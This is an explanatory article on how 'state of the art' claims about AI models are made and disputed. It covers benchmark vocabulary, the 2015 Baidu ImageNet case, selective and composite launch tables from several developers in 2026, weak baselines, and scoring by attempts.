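# How "state of the art" claims about AI capabilities are made, disputed and used in governance

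## What does "state of the art" mean in an AI report?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a system is "state of the art", or SOTA, when it has the best result yet reported on a given test, or benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues), a review of about 110 studies of the weaknesses of AI tests, says that the models with the best scores on a benchmark's metrics generally count as SOTA. The phrase often appears in more than 30% of the abstracts at major conferences, according to *Position* (Oh, 2026), and companies now use it when they launch new models.

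### The vocabulary of a test result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A well-known example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009. According to the ImageNet entry in *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed form for documenting AI tests, developers get 1.2 million images to train on and 50,000 to check their progress, while the organisers keep the labels of another 100,000 on their own server. Those 100,000 images are a held-out set, meaning tasks whose answers developers cannot see.

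A scoring rule turns a system's answers into a number, which is its score. The common rule for ImageNet, top-5 accuracy, gives a system five guesses about each photograph and awards a point if the right label is among them. People score 94.9% by this rule, an error rate of 5.1%.

A score means little without a baseline, the rival system or earlier result that it has to beat. In 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu reported an ImageNet error rate of 4.58%. The Register (2015) listed its baselines as Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%. A leaderboard ranks such results publicly. The ARC Prize *Leaderboard*, for instance, plots each system's score on a set of puzzle games against its running cost per task.

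A language model by itself only turns input into output, so it needs a harness to play those games, which are called ARC-AGI-3. The harness is the software that passes the model each new state of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The first let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, while the second preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. ARC Prize called both scores state of the art.

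The test budget is the attempts, time, money and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that a system may use on each task. With the first harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at "low" reasoning effort and 62.7% at "max". Yet the low setting cost more in total, about $38,000 against $26,000, so readers cannot infer the effort setting from the total cost, or the cost from the setting.

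Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. If someone posts an exam question and its solution online, and the page ends up in the training data, the model may answer correctly by reproducing the solution rather than solving the problem.

### One phrase, three claims

When a launch announcement calls a model "state of the art", readers may think it has the best reported score on one test, that it is the best model overall, or that it is the most capable technology in existence. The evidence usually concerns only the test score.

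*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) uses a children's book to explain the gap between one test and general ability. Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. He finds rooms for a few arbitrary categories and then a door labelled "Everything Else", which leads outside. The paper argues that benchmarks for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" have the same defect. Any test is a finite collection that particular people put together in a particular setting, and a top score is evidence about that collection. By 2015 three companies had systems with a lower error rate on ImageNet than the human figure, but those systems sorted photographs into a fixed list of labels, which is a small part of what people do with their eyes.

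Averaging over many tests is only a limited remedy. Oh lists four things readers may expect of a state-of-the-art model: a better average, a lead of meaningful size, wins on most tasks, and a ranking that survives small changes to the test. Current practice is to check only the average. Suppose model A scores 95, 60 and 60 on three tasks and model B scores 70, 65 and 65. A has the higher average, 71.7 against 66.7, but B is the better choice for two of the three tasks.

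When models are ranked by their average place across several tasks, adding weak models to the benchmark can change the order of the strong ones. Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this problem in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay that draws on voting theory. For example, if model C beats model D on two tasks and loses to it on a third, C leads with an average place of 1.33 to D's 1.67. Two weaker models are then added. They rank below both C and D on the first two tasks but between them on the third, where C drops from second to fourth. C's average place is now 2 and D's is still 1.67, so D leads, although neither model has changed. Which model is "best overall" therefore depends on the choice of tasks, the method of combining them and sometimes which other models are included.

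A top leaderboard score is even weaker evidence that a system is the "most capable technology in existence", because a leaderboard covers only the systems that somebody ran and reported. It leaves out companies' unreleased models and older techniques that nobody entered. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes an example from 1987, when the first speech-recognition benchmark of DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the state-of-the-art AI of the day could not outperform supposedly "dumb" statistical methods.

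State-of-the-art comparisons also often leave out people. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% counted as state of the art on a test in which humans can solve every game. With the more generous harness, the model passed the human baseline, taking fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call the model artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. The distinction between leading other models and matching people also has legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act bases some duties on a comparison with the most advanced models.

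### What a complete claim contains

Companies' own wording tends to be broad. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has the heading "A new standard for professional work", which doesn't mention a test. A more specific claim, using an invented model and benchmark, would be "Larkspur 2 sets a new state of the art in coding, scoring 84.2% on PatchTest." A reader would need eight pieces of information to check that claim or compare another model with Larkspur 2.

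| Part of the claim | What the reader needs | In the launch sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release and its settings, such as reasoning effort | Name only |
| Benchmark version and task subset | The edition of the test, and whether the model faced all of it | Name only |
| Harness | The prompts, tools and memory available to the model | Missing |
| Test budget | The limits on attempts, tokens, time and money | Missing |
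| Scoring method | What counts as a success, and whether the figure is a single run, an average or the best of several | Missing |
| Rivals | The systems in the comparison | Missing |
| Source of each rival's score | Whether the developer ran the rival or copied a published figure | Missing |
| Date | The day on which the comparison held | Missing |

A full version might read: "On 3 March 2026 Larkspur 2 (March release, high reasoning effort) solved 421 of the 500 tasks in PatchTest 1.2, or 84.2%, at one attempt per task, in our own harness, for at most $2 a task. We ran four rivals under the same conditions, and the best of them solved 410." This is a much smaller claim than a "new state of the art" in "coding", because it covers only 500 tasks and a lead of 11 tasks over four particular systems.

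Readers can easily overlook where the rivals' scores came from. If the developer had tuned its harness for weeks but taken the rivals' score of 410 from someone else's test, which used a plainer harness, the 11-task difference could come from the harness rather than the model. The date matters because rivals improve and published figures change. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported revisions to five metrics after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize has dealt with the harness problem by publishing labelled results from both harnesses.

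### How shared tests came to rank methods

The method behind these claims is older than today's AI companies. Researchers split a dataset in two, let everyone use the training part however they like, and rank the resulting models on the test part. Hardt dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s but says they only became popular in the late 1980s. Funding was part of the reason. AI research had often promised more than it delivered, and Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, wanted firmer grounds for judging the speech projects that the agency paid for. He had the US standards institute, NIST, build shared sets of recordings, and he graded the projects by their scores on them. Many people in speech research now credit that programme with starting decades of progress, though Quanta Magazine also says a poor result in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI funding.

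The practice's main success was ImageNet. In 2012 a neural network with eight layers beat every other method at classifying ImageNet's photographs by a wide margin, and much of the field moved to neural networks. Companies then competed over fractions of a percentage point, some of which depended on telling a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer spaniel. ImageNet's organisers (2015) noted that new results drew attention from industry and the popular press. They wrote this in the notice that began the first big scandal of the leaderboard era.

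To protect the held-out images, ImageNet's organisers allowed two submissions a week to their test server. In a second notice, on 2 June, the organisers (ImageNet, 2015) named a team from Baidu as the group that had got round this limit. The team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, when the rule would have allowed about 48 submissions. It made more than 40 of its submissions within five days in March.

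The organisers gave two reasons why this mattered even though the team never saw the answers. A team that submits many nearly identical systems can keep the one that scores best, and that score will be partly luck. It can also use the test results to guide its research, which turns the test into training material. Either advantage may be small, but Baidu led Google by only 0.22 percentage points, or about 220 photographs in 100,000. The organisers declared Baidu's results not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to take part for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised to the ImageNet community for a "mistake". Baidu held an inquiry and dismissed Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the charge of cheating was baseless.

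### Why benchmarks worked, and why they may stop

Thousands of research groups spent years tuning their methods against the same few public tests, much as Baidu's team did in six months, but without breaking any rules. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, appears in more than 15,000 papers. Under statistical theory, researchers should use a test set only once, so this reuse should have reduced the rankings to noise. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and asks why the mistake helped the field.

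Hardt (2026) argues in the book *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, not for the scores they produce. The best-known evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by following the method used for the original. As Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate*, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Other researchers made ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public leaderboards of more than a hundred online competitions with final rankings on data that the organisers had used only once,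 and found little sign that contestants had overfitted their entries to the public test.

This is good evidence that climbing leaderboards led researchers towards better methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes beating the state of the art on a relevant benchmark as the "iron rule" by which the field justifies a new algorithm, and counts a 2024 Nobel Prize among the rewards of benchmark-driven research. The same evidence is weaker support for any single SOTA claim. On one version of the new ImageNet test, none of the 13 best models moved by more than one place, but the first and second swapped.

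Hardt also thinks that the conditions behind this success no longer hold. The ImageNet contestants all trained on the same images. Today's language models train on huge crawls of the internet, and nobody outside the developer knows how much test-like material each model was trained on, so a worse model may score higher because it trained on more of it. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material just before the test. Benchmarks that combine many tasks have the voting problem described above, which has no perfect solution. Finally, models are becoming better than the people who mark their answers. Models used as markers are biased towards their own output, and when the model under test is at least as good as the marker, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

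Koyejo, a researcher at Stanford, accepts the ImageNet result as proof that rankings can survive a new test, but not that they always will. "A benchmark can be a bad thermometer and a good compass," Koyejo writes. Developers mostly need the compass, a reliable ranking of models. If it misleads them, they lose a training run of their own. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to allow needs the thermometer, because the decision depends on how capable the system is rather than which rival it beat. A company in doubt can run a pilot first, but a regulator often cannot, and if the measurement is wrong, the harm falls on people who had no part in it.

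## How do authors choose the benchmarks and rivals they report?

A company that launches a model decides which benchmarks to report and which rivals' scores to print beside its own. These choices now largely determine what the public considers state of the art, because developers announce most results in press releases and blog posts rather than in peer-reviewed papers. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) documents the choices that 11 developers made over one year.

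### What 11 developers highlighted in 2025

Baack and colleagues read the main announcement of each of 139 model releases and noted by hand every benchmark in it. The releases came from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The researchers chose all eleven for their standing on a popular chatbot leaderboard and their place in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. They found no benchmarks in 27 of the announcements and 231 different benchmarks between them in the other 112.

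Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each reported by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most common, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics contest, appeared in only 46.8% of releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers chose their tests independently, two releases picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time.

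The 63.2% figure somewhat overstates how much benchmark choices differ. It counts each benchmark once, however often it is used, so a test that one company mentioned once has the same weight as AIME 2025. The study also covers models that generate images, audio or video, and there is little reason to test a video generator and a coding model on the same benchmark.

To rank the benchmarks by popularity, the researchers multiplied the number of developers that used a test by the number of releases that mentioned it, and took the square root. A test that four developers used in nine releases would score 6, while one that a single developer used in 16 releases would score 4. This stops a company with many releases from pushing its favourite test to the top. AIME 2025 came first, followed by GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The order varied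 with the developer's region and the type of model. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench ranked first for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 14th for closed ones.

Developers also disagreed about what the same test measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai filed it under "reasoning" in some releases, and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". One company can therefore claim a lead in reasoning with a score that another would report as a lead in coding. The most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning are also narrower than that label suggests, because they are mostly about science and mathematics. GPQA Diamond consists entirely of chemistry, physics and biology,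 and mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. About three-quarters of releases reported at least one of the five most popular tests in this group.

Companies increasingly write the benchmarks as well. People in industry made up 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, academics 39.0%, and government staff 0.4%. The industry share was 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025, and 64.5% for the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers chose. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. Timing may explain part of the rise, since a company can use its new benchmark in its next announcement while an academic one takes longer to spread, but one year of data is not enough to tell.

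The study has other limits. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories, although the others reviewed the results. Bohacek once worked for Google DeepMind, one of the developers in the sample. More importantly, the researchers wanted to know how companies advertise to the public, so they looked only at announcements and left out model cards (also called system cards), the longer technical documents that often accompany a launch. They found that none of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements addressed safety or bias, but companies may well have run such tests without advertising them.

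When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the benchmarks in its announcement were more favourable to the model than those in its system card. Fable 5.1 beats every older model on all seven benchmarks in the announcement's table, which Zeeb (2026) covers in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*. In five of the 14 rows of the summary table in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an older model has the best score. Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, leads on two versions of the programming test SWE-bench. Fable 5 leads on a health test and on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol leads on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. None of those five rows is in the announcement. Anthropic also left out some benchmarks that Fable 5.1 won, such as SWE-bench Pro, where it scored 81.2% to Opus 5's 79.2%.

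### Four launches in one week

Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models in the same week. Meta released its model on 2 September and was trying to keep pace with the other three, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). All four published a score on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026), an issue of a newsletter about AI models, compares the four scores and traces the sources of the rivals' scores in each company's tables.

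| New model | DeepSWE score at launch | Source of the rivals' DeepSWE scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4% | No rivals in the system card's DeepSWE section |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7% | The benchmark's public leaderboard |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% | The benchmark's public leaderboard |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1% | Fable 5.1's score matches Anthropic's own figure |

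The four scores came from separate tests under partly disclosed conditions, so they don't establish that Muse Spark 1.3 is the best of the four models at programming and Fable 5.1 by far the worst. Marie found that Google, Meta and, very probably, OpenAI had each published a composite table, meaning a comparison table whose scores come from different sources and test conditions.

Meta's DeepSWE comparison was one of the more careful ones. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), Meta ran its own model with a harness called mini-swe-agent and took the other scores from the benchmark's leaderboard, which the company Datacurve maintains and where every model uses the same harness. On 4 September the leaderboard listed Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 74% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73%, with no entry for Muse Spark 1.3. Meta's lead over Opus 5 was thus 1.4 points, or about one and a half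 of the benchmark's 113 tasks. Datacurve publishes an uncertainty range for each model, but Meta gave only a single number.

Meta also got its 75.4% by running the model at "max" reasoning effort, a setting that customers could not yet use and that Meta planned to offer after more safety testing. The company's own description of the model was fairly modest. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the model was "very competitive with frontier models".

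The table in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* compares the model only with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. It omits every Gemini model and Fable 5, which had been available for about three months. It also omits Fable 5.1, but that had come out only a day earlier. Anthropic's summary table has no models from Google or Meta. Either company's model could therefore have the best score in its own table even if an omitted model scored higher.

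Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model card, does not explain how the company tested the model on benchmarks and refers readers to a separate methodology page. According to Marie's description of that page, Google uses the scores that rival companies report for themselves by default. It made exceptions for several tests, including DeepSWE, for which it took rivals' scores from Datacurve, and GDPval-AA, a test of office work, for which it took them from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, a method statement for an earlier model, states the same default and adds two rules that protect rivals. Google uses the score from a rival's highest reasoning setting if one exists, and it runs the rival itself on tests where it can find no published score. Google also included results where its own model did not come first. Gemini 3.8 Flash came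 first in eight of the 14 rows in the launch table that Vellum describes.

OpenAI seems to have reused scores that other companies had published, rather than running all the models itself. Anthropic had published scores of 55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3 for four models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's command line. Marie found the same four numbers in the table for GPT-6 Astra, followed by Google's figure of 19.1 for Gemini. Three scores on Humanity's Last Exam also matched. This is an inference from the numbers, but if OpenAI had run all of those models itself, it would be very unlikely to get identical results to a tenth of a point.

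Fable 5.1's 67.4% is the strangest of the DeepSWE figures, because Opus 5, an older model from the same company, had 74% on the public leaderboard. Anthropic averaged its score over five trials but named no harness in its section on the test, so part of the gap may come from the set-up. Anthropic's own explanation is that DeepSWE marks answers with hidden tests often written around one reference solution, and it found cases in which Fable 5.1 failed for doing more than the task required, such as checking inputs for errors. That may be true, but all models face the same hidden tests, and the system card does not estimate how many points Fable 5.1 lost this way.

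The choice of rival can greatly change the size of a reported lead. GPT-6 Astra's score of 74.1% is 6.7 points above that of Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.1, but only 0.1 points above that of Anthropic's Opus 5. Either gap could accurately be reported as a lead over "Anthropic", but only the larger one would attract much attention.

### One model with two scores

Anthropic's and Meta's tables report very different results for Opus 5 on two tests, OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench. OSWorld 2.0 measures how well a model operates a computer through its screen, and AutomationBench tests it on carrying out business procedures from start to finish.

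| Model | OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic's table | OSWorld 2.0, Meta's table | AutomationBench, Anthropic's table | AutomationBench, Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | – | 31.4% | – |
| Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 62.7% | 19.6% | 46.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 66.9% | – | 49.6% |

The OSWorld figures give credit for partly finished tasks. When only finished tasks count, Opus 5 scores 39.6% in Anthropic's table and 31.4% in Meta's, so the gap is not explained by one company choosing a more lenient scoring rule. The figures more likely come from different versions of the test. Zeeb relays a footnote in which Anthropic says that it used task files from August 2026 and that the results are not comparable with earlier ones. Meta's figure may come from older files, but nobody has confirmed this. Test versions don't similarly explain the gap on AutomationBench,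 where Opus 5's score nearly doubles from one table to the other. Differences in the harness, tools or test budget could account for that gap.

These differences can reverse a ranking. On AutomationBench, Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 in Anthropic's table, and Opus 5 narrowly beat Muse Spark 1.3 in Meta's table. Together, these results weakly suggest that Fable 5.1 is the best of the three. But a new table that used each company's score for its own model would show Muse Spark 1.3 at 49.6% and Fable 5.1 at 31.4%, putting Meta ahead by 18 points.

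Google took Opus 5's 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 from Anthropic's announcement. The comparison is sound if Google ran Gemini on the August task files. If it used the older files, the table overstates Opus 5's performance relative to Gemini's, an error that would disadvantage Google.

The choice of benchmark version can change which model leads, even when the developer states the version. Meta reported results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 by 88.8% to 86.7%. Anthropic reported results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 52.3% to 37.3%. Anthropic had a good reason to use the newer version, because the older ones were very sensitive to time limits and computing resources. But a claim to lead "on Terminal-Bench" that week could have been true of either model, depending on the version.

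### When is it fair to copy a score?

There are good reasons to copy a rival's published score instead of running the test again. Some tests take a very long time. FrontierSWE has 34 tasks on which the strongest models often work for nearly 20 hours each, so five trials of each task could take more than 3,000 hours per rival. Marie also points out that a published score can be better evidence than a new run in which the tester uses an unfamiliar model badly. A company usually knows how to get the best results from its own model and has a strong incentive to do so.

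Anthropic's reporting on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a good example of how to copy a rival's score fairly. The company took GPT-5.6 Sol's 37.3% from the public leaderboard and said so. It also ran its own older models and printed their leaderboard scores for comparison. Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's test and 51.8% on the leaderboard, and Fable 5 scored 42.0% and 44.5%. These pairs of scores are close, which gives a reader some reason to trust comparisons between Anthropic's results and the leaderboard's. The harnesses still differed, since Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, but each harness was made by the model's own developer.

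Copying rivals' scores becomes unfair when the new model gets better treatment, as in the Larkspur 2 example in the previous section. Marie adds that the rivals' scores may also be older or come from lower reasoning settings. Every number in such a table may be correct, but the layout wrongly suggests that the models were tested under equal conditions.

Disclosing differences in how models were tested helps, but readers still have to judge whether a difference matters. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Anthropic compared its models' results on a random 1,000 files with the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.6 Sol on all 17,900. Anthropic said that results on the smaller set had previously been within 0.01 of those on the full set, on a scale from 0 to 1. That error is small relative to Fable 5.1's score of 0.843, but it would be too large for comparing two models whose scores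 differ by only 0.01.

A developer can also unintentionally put its own older model at a disadvantage. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, nearly twice Fable 5's 17.1%. But Zeeb notes that Fable 5 scored zero on any task that its safety filters interrupted, so some of the apparent gain in ability comes from a change in the filters.

Meta tried to be generous to rivals. According to Tenten, when Meta had several scores for a rival, it chose the highest comparable one. It also warned that its settings for other companies' models were a best effort and might not be ideal. Choosing the highest score doesn't help, though, if every available score came from a poor set-up. The cleanest solution is for one outside organisation to run all the models. Cursor did this for the coding test CursorBench, and Proximal did it for FrontierSWE.

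### Rivals that nobody tuned

Academic researchers usually do run rival methods themselves, which exposes them to the danger Marie mentions. A machine-learning method has many settings that researchers must choose, such as how quickly the model adjusts to its errors during training. Tuning means trying many combinations and keeping the best. If an old method and a new one both score 70% with standard settings and 75% after tuning, researchers who tune only the new one will report a five-point advance, although the methods are equally good. They may do this in good faith, because people naturally put more work into their own ideas.

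In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retested the LSTM, a type of neural network from 1997 that several newer designs had supposedly surpassed. They tuned it and some of its successors with the same automatic search. Such models are usually scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. On a standard collection of newspaper text, the tuned LSTM reached 58.3, while the published results for two newer designs of similar size were 65.4 and 64.0. The LSTM had remained the state of the art, but nobody had tuned it well enough to show this.

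Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found the same thing in image search in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Papers in that field had reported more than twice the accuracy of decade-old methods. But newer papers had often used a stronger underlying network than the older work they used for comparison, and some had used the test data to decide when to stop training. The three researchers gave every method the same network and the same amount of tuning. On a benchmark of bird photographs, a 2006 method then scored about 68% and a 2019 method about 67%.

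In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences on recommendation systems, which suggest films or products to users, and succeeded with seven. When properly tuned, simple older techniques, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of those seven. The seventh beat the simple techniques but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

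The problem persists with language models. In 2025 many papers proposed ways to improve a model's mathematical reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and receives rewards for good answers. The baseline in these papers is normally the same model before the extra training. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared papers of this kind and found that most reported much lower scores for the original model than its developer or standardised tests had. In several cases the original model, when properly tested, outscored the "improved" one. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), as summarised in Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* (2026), showed that the ranking of state-of-the-art reasoning models can change with the wording of the prompt, the random starting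 point and even the hardware.

These replications don't show how common weak baselines are, because their authors picked fields or papers that already looked doubtful. A random sample of AI research would probably look better. The ImageNet rankings in the previous section held up well on new data, perhaps partly because every team entered and tuned its own system. The replications do show that a whole field can report steady progress for years without beating its best older method.

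### Papers that test outdated models

Weak rivals make a new system look better than it is. Outside the AI laboratories, researchers often make the opposite mistake. They test an old or cheap model, find that it does badly, and report that "AI" cannot do the task. Gringras and Salahshoor give the invented example of a clinical study of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, without a reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads either has no reason to suspect that better models exist.

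To measure how far papers lag behind, the researchers searched a large index of academic work for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of the 112,303 they found, they kept the 18,574 that tested named models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They used a language model to extract the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers. They then compared its output with that of other companies' models on a sample of 150 papers.

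They then scored each paper's model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 has 150 points. If a paper tested several models, they generally used the best one. The gap is the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the paper's tests, minus the score of the paper's model.

The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, and it grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which is one generation later and one size larger, are 7.9 points apart. Some of the gap arises because companies release models every few months and studies take much longer. Some arises because researchers test cheaper models, such as GPT-4o mini when the full GPT-4o is available.

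The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text state when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that give a date and whose model has a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the main figure. Either the estimated dates are too late, which would inflate the gap, or researchers who record their dates also tend to use better models. There is a gap even without the estimated dates, but the figure of "about ten points" depends on them. The sample is also incomplete, as Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers published since 2023 in two large subject areas.

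Gringras and Salahshoor report that a separate study, by Bin Tareaf and colleagues (2026), supports the general trend. It looked at 11,628 records in the medical database PubMed and found that the time between the release of the newest model a paper named and the paper's publication is also growing.

Missing details make the lag harder to correct for. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off, but only 21.2% of the full papers on such models report whether it was on. Several small handicaps can also combine into a large one. If each of nine handicaps leaves a model with 95% of its performance, together they leave it with 63%. If each leaves it with 90%, together they leave it with 39%. This calculation assumes the handicaps are independent, but Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that in practice they interact and sometimes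 compensate for one another.

The audit does not show that any of the papers reached a wrong conclusion, because the researchers did not repeat any of the experiments with better models. They write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". The best model may also fail a task that a cheap model fails. The researchers object more strongly to how papers describe their results. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusion about AI or language models in general rather than about the model tested, and that the odds of such wording rise by about 23% with each year of publication. An abstract that named the model, its settings and the date of the test would remain accurate after better models came out.

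## How much do the test settings change a score?

How much the settings matter depends mostly on the kind of test. On a multiple-choice exam, changing the instructions usually moves a recent model's score by a few points at most. On a test in which the model takes hundreds of steps and must remember what it learns, changing the harness alone can add tens of points and put a different company in the lead. This happened in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games, where OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how to test OpenAI's models.

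### Prompt, temperature and reasoning effort

GPQA Diamond is a simple benchmark of 198 very hard science questions, each with four possible answers. Yet when Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four programs for running it, each program used a different prompt, meaning the instructions that accompany each question. Only two of the prompts include an instruction to think step by step. The programs also differ in their default temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each next token. One program uses 0, at which the model takes the likeliest token, two use 0.5 and one uses 1. At higher temperatures, the model chooses less likely tokens more often.

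Changing the prompt and temperature hardly affected the score when Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread of about 12 questions, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test without changing anything. Epoch AI also found that developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond match those of independent testers.

Prompts matter more when a model has to act over many turns. In its original ARC-AGI-3 prompt, ARC Prize told models that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn, as a hint that they could leave themselves notes. GPT and Gemini models missed the hint, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a series of posts from 1 June. They replied with only a command such as "ACTION1", so they had no notes for the next turn.

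ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite notes explicitly. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. The record it announced that day, 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, therefore came from a different prompt than the scores it beat. The new wording probably had little effect on Opus 4.8's score, since ARC Prize had seen the problem only in GPT and Gemini models. But the older scores of those models may be too low.

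The reasoning effort setting determines how long a model works on a problem before it answers. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles that involve no game-playing, Opus 4.8 scored 62.2% at low effort, 71.7% at medium and 72.1% at high. The cost per task was $1.68, $2.39 and $2.74, respectively. A composite table that gave only the low-effort score would understate the model's high-effort performance by about ten points.

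Testers cannot always run the highest setting. ARC Prize left out Opus 4.8's "max" score on ARC-AGI-2 because requests to the model kept timing out. It ran Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at "high" because the testing window was short (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

### How many attempts does the model get?

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a tester has to decide how many answers to collect and how to turn them into one score. Pass@1 is the share of questions the model gets right on a single attempt, which testers often estimate by averaging over several attempts. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Majority voting, which developers often label cons@k, uses the most common of k answers as the final one. The table applies each method to an invented model that answers three questions five times each.

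| Right answer | The model's five answers | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, A, A, A, C | 80% | Solved | Right |
| B | B, B, A, C, D | 40% | Solved | Right |
| C | D, D, D, D, C | 20% | Solved | Wrong |
| Score | | 47% | 100% | 67% |

The same 15 answers give a score of 47%, 67% or 100%. Pass@k rises quickly with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 10% chance per attempt has a pass@10 of 65% and a pass@64 of 99.9%. Pass@k is a reasonable measure when the user can check each attempt, for example by running a program to see if it works, but it is misleading when the user cannot pick out a right answer from the 64.

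Majority voting needs no answer key, but it only helps if the model's mistakes vary. It helped on the second question, where the wrong answers were all different, and made the result worse on the third, where the model kept making the same mistake.

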